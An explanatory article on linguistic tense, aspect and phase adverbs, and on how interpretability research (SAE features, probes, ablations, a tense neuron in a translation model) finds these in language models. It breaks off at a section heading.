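# How language models represent whether an event is ongoing, completed or simultaneous with another

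## Tense, aspect and the units inside a language model

Tense marks when an event happens relative to the moment of speech or another reference point, as in "she walked" (past) and "she walks" (present). Grammatical aspect marks how the speaker views the event in time, for example as ongoing ("she was leaving") or completed ("she had left"). Adverbs such as "still", "already" and "not yet" also place events in time, by relating the present phase of a situation to an earlier one.

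Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, use all of these forms fluently after training on text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have looked for the components that carry this information. They have good evidence about tense, less about aspect and very little about the adverbs. Their experiments use categories from linguistics that are less clear-cut than their names suggest.

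### Speech time, event time and reference time

In *The Tenses of Verbs* (1947), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described tense using three points: speech time (S), event time (E) and reference time (R), the time from which the speaker looks at the event. He pointed out that comparing only event time with speech time gives three tenses (before, simultaneous and after), while English has more. In his example, "Peter had gone", Peter went before some other past moment. That moment is the reference time, and the surrounding story usually supplies it.

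In his notation, a comma joins points that coincide, and a dash separates an earlier point from a later one. It represents five forms of "leave" as follows.

| Sentence | Order of the points | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| She left | E, R — S | The leaving and the time spoken about coincide, before now |
| She has left | E — S, R | The leaving is earlier, but the time spoken about is now |
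| She had left | E — R — S | The leaving precedes a time that is itself past |
| She was leaving | E, R — S, with E stretched out | The leaving is under way at a past time |
| She will be leaving | S — E, R, with E stretched out | The leaving is under way at a future time |

The future is the least certain entry because Reichenbach allowed two analyses of it. In "Now I shall go" the reference time is the present, while in "I shall go tomorrow" it is in the future, along with the event. "She will be leaving at noon tomorrow" fits the second analysis.

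"She left" and "She has left" can describe the very same departure. What differs is R, and the difference has consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) illustrates them with a lost watch. "Yesterday, I lost my watch, but I have found it again" is fine. "I have lost my watch, but I have found it again" is odd in English, because the perfect ties the loss to the present, where the watch should still be missing. (The German equivalent is acceptable, so this is a fact about the English perfect and not about perfects in general.)

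"The past" is ambiguous as a thing to search for in a model, because either the event or the reference time can precede the moment of speech. The event precedes it in "left", "has left" and "had left", while the reference time precedes it in "left", "had left" and "was leaving". A component that responds as strongly to "has left" as to "left" is probably tracking when the event happened rather than the grammatical tense, since "has left" is a present-tense form.

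According to Reichenbach, time adverbs and conjunctions also attach to the reference time (R). In "I had met him yesterday", yesterday is R, and the meeting may have happened the day before. In "I had mailed the letter when John came", the two clauses share a reference time, although the mailing came first. Two clauses joined by "when" therefore don't always describe simultaneous events.

The event time (E), reference time (R) and speech time (S) can be ordered in thirteen ways, if some may coincide. Reichenbach reduced these to nine by ignoring the direct relation between E and S, which he thought usually irrelevant. Each of the nine places R before, at or after S, and E before, at or after R. The six tenses that English grammar recognises cover seven of the nine, because the simple future covers two. For the other two, in which the event comes after a past or a future reference time, English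 mostly uses paraphrases such as "I shall be going to see him".

### Aspect and the English grid

Reichenbach's account of ongoing events is limited. He called the "-ing" forms "extended" tenses and took them to indicate that the event covers a stretch of time, or sometimes that it repeats, as in "women are wearing larger hats this year". Apotheloz, in a critical reading of the 1947 text, finds this part of the model too simple. The same hour-long departure can be described as "she left" or "she was leaving", so the length of the event cannot be what distinguishes the two forms.

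Later linguists describe the contrast as a difference in viewpoint. Bernard Comrie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, defined aspects as "different ways of viewing the internal temporal constituency of a situation". The perfective presents a situation as a single whole, while the imperfective presents it from inside, without its end. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) gives the example "John was eating a sandwich when Susan entered". The eating is imperfective and the entering is perfective, and Susan enters during the eating.

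Work on language models mostly starts from verb forms. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) combines three tenses with four aspects to get twelve English forms. The grid below shows them for the verb "leave".

| | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | leaves | left | will leave |
| Progressive | is leaving | was leaving | will be leaving |
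| Perfect | has left | had left | will have left |
| Perfect progressive | has been leaving | had been leaving | will have been leaving |

In principle, every aspect occurs in every tense, so the grid lets an experimenter vary one while holding the other fixed. But its rows don't all mark the same kind of distinction. The progressive marks viewpoint, while the perfect places the event before the reference time (R). For that reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the perfect as a relative tense, a tense whose anchor need not be the present. A classifier that sorts sentences into these four rows therefore has to distinguish both whether the event is under way at R and whether it began or happened before R. The perfect is also easy to confuse with the perfective. They differ, since the perfect progressive "she has been working" is perfect in form but presents the work as ongoing.

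A grammatical form also doesn't always have the meaning its name suggests. "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow" is a present-tense sentence about the future, and "John walks" describes a habit. "I am going to Paris" can announce a plan when nothing is yet in progress. Many linguists don't count "will" as a tense marker, since it can express willingness, as in "He will go swimming in dangerous water". When a component inside a model responds to progressive sentences, it may be responding to the string "be + -ing" or to the meaning "in progress". Researchers can't determine which from ordinary examples, where the two occur together.

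### Built-in endpoints

Telicity is whether an event description has a built-in endpoint. "Build a house" has one, reached when the house is complete. "Run" has none, so a runner who stops after a minute has still run. Adverbials of duration show the difference, since one writes a letter *in* an hour but swims *for* an hour.

In *Time, Tense and Aspect in Natural Language Database Interfaces*, Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch used pairs of yes/no questions as a practical test, because their program had to answer questions about past events correctly. If the answer to "Was John running?" is yes, so is the answer to "Did John run?". But a yes to "Was John building a house?" doesn't determine the answer to "Did John build a house?", since he may have stopped before finishing. Semanticists call this pattern the imperfective paradox.

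Telicity depends on more than the verb, although dictionaries of verb classes exist. "Run" and "drink wine" have no endpoint, but "run to the station" and "drink a bottle of wine" do. Androutsopoulos and colleagues handled this by entering two separate verbs "run" in their lexicon, one of which requires a destination or a distance. This is reasonable for a database, but it is a poor guide to what a language model might do, because the model has to work out the endpoint from the whole phrase. The subject can matter too. "Visitors arrived all night" is normal, but "Chapman arrived all night" is impossible.

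Grammatical aspect and telicity vary independently. "She was building a house" describes an event with a built-in endpoint, without indicating whether that endpoint was reached. "She ran" has no built-in endpoint but presents the run as a whole. Friedrich and colleagues note that some authors use "boundedness" to mean telicity. The term is more useful for a different property, whether the action is understood as having reached a limit in its context. "She ran for an hour" is atelic but bounded, because running has no built-in endpoint but this run stopped. "She was building a house" is telic but unbounded.

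### Other ways of marking time

The English grid is unusual. Russian, for example, marks the contrast between perfective and imperfective with pairs of verbs. *Pisal* and *napisal* both translate as "wrote", but Russian requires *pisal* when a telephone call interrupts Petr while he is writing a letter, and *napisal* when he writes the letter and takes it to the post office. Both verbs are in the past tense and differ only in aspect.

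Mandarin verbs have no tense endings, and separate words mark aspect. Friedrich and colleagues describe four of these words. *Le* and *guo* are perfective. With *le*, "he entered the room" suggests that he is still there, while with *guo* it suggests that he entered at some point and has since left. *Zhengzai* and *zhe* are imperfective. *Zhengzai* marks an action in progress, and *zhe* emphasizes a resulting state, as in "the door is open".

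Of the 222 languages sampled in Dahl and Velupillai's *The Past Tense*, 88 have no past tense. Their rough rule is that a language with a past tense uses it when the topic time (a later name for something close to R) precedes the moment of speech. Bohnemeyer, in *Aspect, temporal anaphora, tenselessness*, similarly defines a tenseless language as one in which no word part or construction has the relation between utterance time and topic time as part of its meaning. His candidates include Mandarin, Yucatec Maya and Kalaallisut (the language of Greenland), which are also on the list of tenseless languages that Toosarvandani (2025) reviews. Some semanticists reply that such languages have an unpronounced tense. Either way, their speakers can still talk about the past through aspect, adverbs and context.

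Language models learn from many languages at once, but few languages combine tense and aspect as regularly as English. For this reason, Klerings and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, whose training text is mainly English, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which focuses on English and Chinese, on English sentences only. Their results therefore cover English combinations of tense and aspect. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether Qwen uses the same internal mechanisms for the Chinese aspect marker *le* and the English "has left".

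### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. Llama splits "snowing" into "snow" and "ing", so the ending that combines with a form of "be" to make the English progressive gets its own token. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

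Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads the vector at each position, computes an update and adds it back to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. A layer has two main parts. Attention copies information from other positions, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already at the position. In models that generate text from left to right, attention cannot copy information from later positions. In "She was leaving", the vector at "was" can therefore contain past tense, but not the fact that the departure is ongoing, because thatq depends on the later word "leaving". At "leaving", attention can bring in "was" and any words between the two. The information a researcher can find therefore depends on which position they measure.

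### Neurons, directions and sparse features

Researchers ascribe meanings to several kinds of internal element, which can all be called "units". The most concrete is the neuron, found in the feed-forward part of a layer. Its activation is a single number, computed by taking a weighted sum of the incoming vector and applying a simple nonlinear function. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

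A direction is a vector *v* of length one in the same space as the activations, and the dot product *h · v* measures how far an activation *h* points that way. Much of this research rests on the hypothesis that models store properties such as "past" as directions. Klerings and colleagues estimate one direction for each value of tense and each value of aspect. For the future tense, for example, they average the activations over future-tense sentences and correct the result for how activations vary within that group. Past, present and future each get a separate direction, and whether the three lie along a single axis depends on the model's geometry.

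Individual neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron often serves several meanings. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has two neurons and stores past tense as the pattern (1, 1) and ongoing aspect as (1, −1). Then "left" produces (1, 1), "is leaving" produces (1, −1), and "was leaving" produces their sum, (2, 0). The first neuron is active in all three cases, so someone who watches only that neuron will struggle to name what it does. The direction (1, 1) is much easier to interpret. Half the dot product with it is 1 for "left", 0 for "is leaving" and 1 for "was leaving", so it tracks only past tense.

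Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions. If the model also has to represent negation, the new direction must overlap with at least one of the first two. Real models have thousands of dimensions but probably have to represent far more properties than that. They seem to do this by using many nearly perpendicular directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as most properties are absent at any given token, so that the overlaps seldom interfere.

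A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to undo the overlap. It learns to rebuild an activation vector as a weighted sum of patterns from a large stock, and its training pushes almost all the weights to zero. Each pattern together with its weight is an SAE feature. Ideally, a feature has one meaning, such as "progressive verb", and is inactive everywhere else. Researchers still have to find out what a feature responds to, usually by reading the passages where its weight is highest, and a label chosen this way is a guess until an experiment tests it.

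A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as past tense, from a model's activations. An ablation removes or neutralises a unit while the model runs, to test which behaviour changes. A steering intervention adds or amplifies a direction or feature during the run to push the output towards a property. For a direction *v* of length one, ablation can replace the activation *h* with *h* − (*h · v*)*v*, which removes the part of *h* along *v*, and steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

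### One phrase, four candidates

Suppose a researcher finds a unit that is strongly active on "leaving" in "She was still leaving". The phrase is past and progressive, implies that the departure had already been going on, and contains the word "still". This phrase alone can't show which of these four features the unit responds to. The grid of twelve forms can't fully separate them either, because it doesn't include adverbs, and Klerings and colleagues explicitly leave temporal adverbs to later work.

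Other sentences can distinguish between the candidate interpretations. If the unit represents past tense, "She left" should also activate it. If it represents ongoing aspect, "She is leaving" should activate it. A unit for continuation from an earlier time should be active on "She remains ill", which has neither "still" nor a progressive verb. If the unit is active on "She drinks still water", it may be tracking only the word "still".

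## What "still", "already" and "currently" mean, and which units respond to them

Researchers need to know what "still" adds to a sentence before they can tell whether a unit tracks the word or the idea of continuation. "It is raining" and "It is still raining" both mean that rain is falling, but the second also conveys that the rain began earlier. Linguists group "still" with "already", "not yet" and "no longer" as phase adverbs.

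### Two yes/no values

Löbner (1989), in *German schon*, developed the standard analysis of German *schon* ("already") and *noch* ("still"), and noted that English, Dutch and French have words with the same use. On his account, each adverb indicates whether a state held earlier and whether it holds at the time the sentence is about, Reichenbach's reference time. The table also includes "currently" for comparison, although it is not one of Löbner's adverbs.

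| Adverb | Held earlier (presupposition) | Holds now (assertion) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| still | yes | yes | The light is still on |
| already | no | yes | The light is already on |
| no longer | yes | no | The light is no longer on |
| not yet | no | no | The light is not on yet |
| currently | open | yes | The light is currently on |

"Now" here means the reference time, so in "At noon the light was still on" it means noon.

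A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. It remains when the sentence is denied or turned into a question, so "The light is no longer on" and "Is the light still on?" both presuppose that the light was on before. In *Alternatives for Aspectual Particles*, Krifka presents Löbner's proposal in these terms, with the earlier phase presupposed and the present phase asserted.

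The two values also explain how negation links the adverbs. Denying "The light is already on" gives "The light is not on yet", which changes only the second value. Replacing "on" with its opposite changes both values, so "The light is still off" means the same as "The light is not on yet". Kramer's *Position paper on Phasal Polarity expressions* illustrates how some languages show these links in the words themselves. Spanish for "no longer" is *ya no*, literally "already not", and Spanish for "not yet" is *todavía no*, literally "still not". A unit that responds to *ya* would therefore be active both in sentences that mean "already" and in sentences that mean "no longer".

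"Held earlier" has to mean that the state held without a break up to the reference time, as Löbner's conditions for "still" require. Otherwise, a light that was on yesterday, off overnight and on again this morning would get "yes" for both values, even though "The light is still on" is false.

Most situations allow more than one of the adverbs, which is a harder problem for experiments. Löbner points out that when it is dark, it is usually both already dark and still dark. It is already dark because it was light this afternoon, and still dark because it was dark a minute ago. The adverb shows which earlier phase the speaker starts from. The first value depends on the speaker's perspective, so a model can't work it out from a description of the evening alone.

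Linguists also disagree about whether "still" implies anything about the future. Kramer describes it as implying a later phase in which the state has ended. According to Löbner, "the light is still on" can be true whatever happens afterwards, and the sense that the light may soon go off comes from general rules of conversation. His argument is persuasive, since people can know that a light is still on without knowing anything about the next hour.

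### Whether "already" means "earlier than expected"

"She is already here" often suggests that she came sooner than expected. According to Krifka, van der Auwera's *'Already' and 'still'* (1993) treats this suggestion as part of the meaning of "already", while Löbner and Krifka himself treat it as an inference that hearers usually draw.

One argument for van der Auwera's side uses "finally". Suppose it finally rains after a long drought. Then "It is still not raining" is false, which by Löbner's negation links is equivalent to "It is already raining". So "It is finally raining" should imply "It is already raining". That sounds wrong, because "finally" suggests that the rain came late and "already" suggests that it came early.

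Krifka replies that both speakers assert only that it is raining, and nothing about expectations. "Finally" presupposes lateness, while earliness is only inferred from "already", so the implication from "finally" to "already" is odd but literally true. In a 1999 answer to van der Auwera, Löbner likewise held that "finally" entails "already" in its descriptive meaning, and that the two seem to clash because they emphasize different things.

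The best evidence that "already" doesn't mean "earlier than expected" is one of Löbner's earlier examples, "As I expected, the light was already on", which would otherwise be a contradiction. The speaker of "Susi is already married, Anna isn't yet" may have had no expectations and simply be contrasting two people. Löbner derives the earliness from a comparison that is part of the word's meaning. If the light is already on, it came on early relative to the alternative in which it is still off.

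Kramer gives an example in which "Janet is already sleeping" can have either reading. Fiona and Janet have agreed to watch television at six, and Janet usually goes to bed at eight. If traffic delays Fiona until nine, the sentence contrasts the present with an earlier time. If Fiona arrives at six and finds Janet asleep, it contrasts the present with what Fiona expected to find at that moment. Korean has a separate word for each reading, *imi* and *pelsse*, although linguists disagree about which is which. English uses "already" for both. A language model could still learn to associate "already" with surprise if most of its training examples suggest surprise, so a unit for "already" might also reflect that association.

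The first value of "already" is also in dispute. In an example from Anita Mittwoch, a woman who has applied for American citizenship is asked whether her husband is applying too. She answers, "He is already American, for he was born in America," although there was never a time when he was not American. In *The relationship between schon/already and noch/still* (1993), Mittwoch concluded that neither "already" nor "not yet" presupposes an earlier phase in which the state was absent. Löbner had discussed the same example and thought that the speaker adopts the perspective of the question and then cancels it. Krifka instead weakens the requirement, so that the speakers only have to consider "not American" and "American" in that order, even if the first was never true. The "no" entries in the first column are therefore less secure than the "yes" entries.

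### Why these words are neither tense nor aspect

"Still" occurs in every tense, as in "she still lives there", "she still lived there" and "she will still live there". "Already" can modify both "had left", where the departure is over, and "was leaving", where it is under way. In both cases, "already" adds only that things were different before. The Russian word for "already" can also be used with verbs of either aspect.

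The choice of adverb depends partly on the verb form, though. "I have already eaten" is normal, but "I have still eaten" is not, at least if "still" means continuation. Löbner's explanation is that having eaten is a state that can't end, so it makes no sense to ask whether it continues. For a similar reason, people say "already late" and "still early" but not the reverse. In ordinary text, "already" should therefore appear with the perfect far more often than "still" does, and a unit that responds to "have + participle" could look like an "already" unit.

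The separation also depends on the language. English uses adverbs for these meanings, but Löbner mentions that Luganda builds them into its verb forms as part of the tense system, and Kramer cites the Swahili markers *-mesha-* ("already") and *-ja-* ("not yet").

The adverbs also don't always concern time. Krifka's examples include "El Paso is still in Texas", where the scale is a route across a map, and "The Honda is still a compact car", where the scale is size. He concludes that the usual name for these words, "aspectual particles", is dubious, and suggests "scale alignment particles". A model might have a unit for this general pattern. That unit would be active on the El Paso sentence even though nothing in the sentence continues through time.

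### What a unit for each value would respond to

The two values lead to different predictions about what a unit should respond to. The table below covers four possibilities.

| What the unit represents | still | already | no longer | not yet | currently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state held earlier | active | inactive | active | inactive | open |
| The state holds now | active | active | inactive | inactive | active |
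| The state has changed | inactive | active | active | inactive | open |
| The state continues | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | open |

The row for change corresponds to a division Kramer draws. "Already" and "no longer" imply that the situation changed at some point, while "still" and "not yet" imply that it has stayed the same so far.

A unit that separates change from continuity can't be just a weighted sum of the first two rows. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, then "still" is (1, 1), "already" is (−1, 1), "no longer" is (1, −1) and "not yet" is (−1, −1). The two adverbs of change, "already" and "no longer", add up to (0, 0), and so do the two adverbs of continuity, "still" and "not yet". Any weighted sum of the two values therefore averages zero over each pair, so no threshold can put both adverbs of change on one side and both adverbs of continuity on the other. If a linear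 probe (a classifier that applies a threshold to a weighted sum) does separate change from continuity, the activations must contain something beyond these two values, such as a separate direction for change or the identity of each word.

The "holds now" row has a different weakness. "No longer" and "not yet" contain a negative word, while "still" and "already" do not. A unit that is inactive on the first pair and active on the second might only be detecting that there is no negative word. "She has stopped smoking" can help distinguish these explanations, because the smoking doesn't hold now and the sentence has no negative word.

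Word order affects which token positions to examine. In "The light is still on", the model reaches "still", which indicates that the state held earlier and holds now, before it reaches "on". In "The light is not on yet", the model can't distinguish "not yet" from plain "not" until the last word.

### A GPT-2 feature for "now", "currently" and "literally"

Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, it gives one or more labels written by a language model and a list of the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. Each token's score on this list comes from comparing the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream with the model's output vector for that token. A positive score means the feature directly raises that token's chance of coming next.

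One entry covers feature 1300 of the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the feature as adverbs of time "such as 'now,' 'currently,' and 'literally.'" GPT-4o mini labeled it "adverbs that indicate frequency or immediacy". The feature is active on about one token in 270. The entry has no example passages, only the notice "No Known Activations", so a reader can't check either label against the text that activates the feature.

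The promoted tokens are more informative. The top ten are "aware", "able", "afraid", "thankful", "obsessed", "interested", "concerned", "jealous", "acquainted" and "grateful". All are adjectives that can follow a form of "be" and an adverb, as in "she is now aware" or "I am literally obsessed", and none is a time word. The suppressed tokens include "occurs", "arises" and "stems", verbs that can't appear in that position.

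"Literally" often stands between "be" and an adjective, as "now" and "currently" do, but it doesn't indicate when something holds. The feature therefore most likely marks an adverb in this position and prepares the model for an adjective. This grammatical reading explains both the adjectives and the suppressed verbs. A temporal reading could explain them too, since the adjectives describe states and the verbs describe events, as expected of a unit for "a state holds now", but it wouldn't explain "literally". If the feature were just as active on "she is truly" as on "she is now", that would rule out the temporal reading.

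### Features for "still"

English "still" has several uses unrelated to continuation in time. "Stand still" means "don't move", "better still" strengthens a comparison, and "Still, we went out" means "nevertheless". These uses help distinguish a unit that represents the word, which should activate on all of them, from one that represents continuation, which should not activate on any.

Neuronpedia labels feature 24254 at layer 0 of GPT-2 small 'instances of the word "Still" in various contexts'. The autoencoder reads the residual stream before attention in the first layer has added information from other words. Each vector contains only the token and its position in the text, so the feature can't distinguish the "still" of "stand still" from the "still" of "still raining".

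It can separate spellings, because GPT-2 has different tokens for "Still" and "still". The capitalised forms have the highest scores, up to 3.30, against 1.70 at most for the lower-case forms. "Nonetheless", "Nevertheless" and "Anyway", which are close in meaning to the "Still" that opens a sentence, are also high on the list. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens, so at this depth the list mainly shows which words have vectors similar to that of "Still". It doesn't mean that the model tends to write "Nonetheless" after "Still".

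A feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B is a better candidate. Neuronpedia lists feature 2553 at layer 5 with the label 'occurrences of the word "still" or related terms'. Its promoted tokens include several spellings of "still" and the Chinese word 依然, which means "still" or "as before" but never "motionless". This suggests that the feature responds to more than spelling. But the list also contains "Stil" and "stil", and *Stil* is German for "style", which is similar to "still" only in spelling. By layer 5 the model has had several chances to use the context, so the feature could in principle be inactive on "stand still" and "better still". If the label is accurate, it is active on both. This entry also has no example passages, so we can't check.

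The label can also be unrelated to the tokens the feature promotes. Neuronpedia labels feature 6860 at layer 10 of the older Gemma 2B 'the repetition of the word "still" across various contexts', but the tokens it promotes most are fragments such as "maneu" and "practition", along with "stockholm" and "bordeaux". At best, this label describes what activates the feature, not its effect on the output.

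### Features for "already", "not yet" and "no longer"

Neuronpedia labels feature 23508 at layer 0 of GPT-2 small 'the word "already" followed by an action'. No feature at that depth could detect this, because the vector at "already" never contains information about the words after it, and before the first layer it contains none about the words before it either. The labelling model was given whole passages and described context that isn't in the feature's input.

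This feature's strongest token is "already", and the next strongest include "currently", "previously", "existing", "presently", "hitherto" and "still". "Currently", "presently" and "still" would fit a unit that represents "the state holds now", but "previously" would not. As with "Still", the list probably shows only that these words have similar vectors.

Neuronpedia has an "already" feature at layer 9 whose label mentions actions or possessions "that have been completed or acquired". Yet one of the tokens the feature promotes is "underway", which describes something unfinished. "Already" requires only that a state is new, as in "The work is already underway", so the mention of completion in the label is a mistake. The promoted tokens are also weak evidence, because none scores above 0.70 and the list includes fragments such as "gebra".

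An "already" feature at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B promotes no distinctive tokens. Neuronpedia lists line breaks, full stops and commas as the tokens the feature promotes most. The feature comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

For the negative adverbs, GPT-2 small has features at several depths. Each entry below has two labels from different labelling models, shortened here.

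| Feature | Label from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, layer 1, index 488 | Something in the past that is no longer true | The phrase "anymore" |
| Neuronpedia, layer 4, index 21861 | The end of a previous state of affairs | The phrase "no longer" |
| Neuronpedia, layer 5, index 287 | Something that has not happened yet | The phrase "yet to" |
| Neuronpedia, layer 7, index 930 | An event or decision that has not happened yet | The word "yet" |
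| Neuronpedia, layer 10, index 594 | Something that has not happened but is expected | The word "yet" |

For the same GPT-2 features, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels all described a meaning, while GPT-4o mini's all named a word or phrase. A reader would conclude from the first set alone that GPT-2 represents phases of situations, and from the second alone that it detects words. GPT-4o mini's full label for the "yet to" feature also includes the claim that the phrase can indicate "ongoing action", although someone who has yet to leave is not leaving.

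The most promising entries come from Gemma 2 2B. According to Neuronpedia, a feature at layer 5 and another at layer 7 both promote "longer", "anymore" and the Chinese 不再 ("no longer"). The layer 5 feature also promotes the Turkish *artık*, and the layer 7 feature also promotes the Danish *længere*. These words come from several languages and mostly share no letters, so spelling can't explain the grouping. The lists fit the single meaning "no longer". We would expect a general unit for "held earlier" to promote words for "still" as well, but neither list includes any.

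*Artık* slightly complicates this reading. It means "no longer" in negative sentences but something like "now, at last" in positive ones, and Kramer reports that van der Auwera named the class of "already" words that mark a late change after it. The layer-5 feature might therefore represent a certain kind of change. English "already" would be a useful test, since a unit for change should respond to it but a unit for "no longer" should not.

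### Token-detecting neurons

Many of these features seem to track a single word, which is unsurprising given similar findings for individual neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis (2024) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, recording only whether each feed-forward neuron was active. In the early layers, many neurons responded to particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Larger models had more of these neurons, and also more "dead" neurons, which were never active on a large and varied collection of text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were dead.

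A neuron can detect a token such as "already" with a simple computation. In OPT, a neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. For example, if the weighted sum is 5 for "already" and at most 2 for every other token, and the constant is −3, the neuron's activation is 2 on "already" and zero on everything else. It detects the word without any information about whether the event is finished. A detector for "no longer" or "not yet" can work in much the same way once attention has copied the first word to the position of the second.

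Voita and colleagues also found that many detectors both promote likely next tokens and remove information about the token that activated them. If a neuron is active on "already" and subtracts "already" from the residual stream, switching it off leaves the later layers with more information about the word. A researcher who expects ablation to reduce that information could misread the result.

In at least some models, the balance between detecting and predicting tokens shifts with depth. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's input weights with the vectors for incoming tokens, and its output weights with the vectors for predicted tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise a coherent group of input tokens were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. The share of features that promote a coherent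 group of output tokens rose from near zero to over half at the final layer. In such a model, the tokens an early feature promotes reveal little about it, even if it detects "already" perfectly.

The pattern was different in Gemma 2, which, like GPT-2, uses the same vectors for input and output. Both measures were high in its early layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. The "still" list at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B might therefore reflect the word the feature responds to as much as the word it predicts.

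### How far to trust an automatic label

An automatic label summarises what a feature's most active passages have in common. Liu and Deng object that this describes the contexts in which a feature is active but leaves out what the feature changes in the model's computation. The "already" labels above are misleading for this reason. They mention completed actions because these often appear near "already".

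A label can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all of these cases but also many where the feature is inactive. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" covers only cases where the feature is active but misses those with "won't".

One common way to score a feature's label is to have a language model guess the feature's activation on each token from the label alone, then correlate the guesses with the real activations. EleutherAI warns that this method favours labels that are too broad. Suppose "still" occurs 100 times in 100,000 tokens, and a feature activates, always at the same strength, only on the 85 uses that concern continuation. A scorer given the label "the word 'still'" would mark all 100 uses, including "stand still" and "better still",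 and its guesses would correlate with the real activations at about 0.92. The label would score very well even though it doesn't separate continuation from the other uses of the word, which is the distinction that matters here.

Liu and Deng's own method doesn't use labelling models, but it is biased towards features whose tokens are spelled alike. To count as "semantic", a feature must promote tokens that resemble each other in spelling as well as in the model's internal vectors. A feature that promotes "still", "Still" and "STILL" does well on the spelling measure, while one that promotes 不再, "anymore" and *artık* would do badly, even though this is better evidence that the feature represents a meaning.

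### Whether anyone has ablated these units

No published experiment appears to have ablated a unit for "still", "already" or "currently" and measured the effect on tense or aspect, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and Deng, who ablated single features of many kinds. They tested 100 "semantic" features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set each feature's activation to zero on the passage where it was highest and measured how much the score of the token most associated with that feature changed. As a control, they removed a "non-semantic" feature of matching size that was active at the same position. The "semantic" feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

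Ablating a "still" feature that passed their test would therefore probably lower the score of the token "still", which would confirm that the feature is linked to the word. To show that it is also linked to time, an experimenter would have to measure the effect on the verb, for example whether ablation makes the model less likely to continue "When I arrived, she was" with "leaving" and more likely to continue it with "gone".

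## How models represent past, present and future

Researchers have changed individual tense units and measured the effect on verbs, but nobody seems to have done this for "still" or "already". The tense results also matter for aspect because completed events in ordinary text are mostly in the past tense, so a unit that seems to represent completion may only represent the past.

### A tense neuron in a translation model

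Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, changed one neuron in an English-to-Spanish translation network and turned past-tense verbs into present-tense ones in 67% of cases. The reverse change worked in 49%. The network was an LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time and is an older design than the transformer. Its encoder represented each English word as 500 numbers, from which its decoder wrote the Spanish. Bau and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron, but they are different from the feed-forward neurons in a transformer.

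Bau and colleagues trained 18 networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three networks for each language, and the other three only reproduced the English input. To look for tense, they labelled the verbs in test sentences automatically and measured how well each neuron alone predicted the label. One of the best neurons, in an English-Arabic network, was positive on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on "published" and "held". Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.56 out of 1. It was also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", probably because their final "-s" looks like a present-tense ending. Bau and colleagues take its response to "held", which has no "-ed", as a sign that the neuron uses context. But the encoder reads the letters of the whole word, so it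 could simply have learned that "held" is a past form.

The comparison between networks is more convincing. For each of the other networks, the researchers found the neuron that correlated most with this one. The absolute correlations reached 0.69 for French and 0.66 for Arabic, but only 0.51 for Chinese, which has no tense endings, and 0.33 for the networks that copied English. A clear tense neuron therefore seems to develop mainly when the output language requires the network to choose a tense.

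To control the translation, they searched the English-Spanish network for the neuron that best predicted the tense of the Spanish word matching each English verb. They then fixed this neuron's value at the verb, based on its average activations for past and for present, and let the decoder translate.

| Spanish translation of the verb | Past to present (1,225 verbs) | Present to past (3,235 verbs) |
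|---|---|---|
| New tense | 67% | 49% |
| No tensed word | 25% | 42% |
| Old tense | 7% | 8% |
| Words in both tenses | 1% | 1% |

The translations rarely kept the old tense. In most of the remaining cases, the translation had no tensed counterpart for the verb, which Bau and colleagues count as a partial success. That is generous, because an intervention that merely damages the translation could have the same result, and some of these verbs may have been translated without tense before the intervention. Still, tense was much easier to control than number (37% at best) or gender (21%), even though those attempts used five neurons.

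The neuron may carry more than tense. When Bau and colleagues changed the tense neuron for "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the verb in the Spanish translation went from *apoyó* to *apoyaba* and then to *apoya*. Both *apoyó* and *apoyaba* are past, but *apoyó* presents the support as a whole and *apoyaba* presents it without marking its beginning or end, so the first change was in aspect. In Chinese the intervention inserted *zhengzai*, which marks an action in progress. In Russian it turned a perfective past verb into an imperfective present one, but Russian perfective verbs have no present tense, so the change in tense required the change in aspect.

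These sentences were hand-picked. The neuron also had to be set to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, far outside the −1 to 1 range of hidden values in a standard LSTM, so the decoder's responses may reveal little about the neuron's normal role.

### Reading tense from a language model

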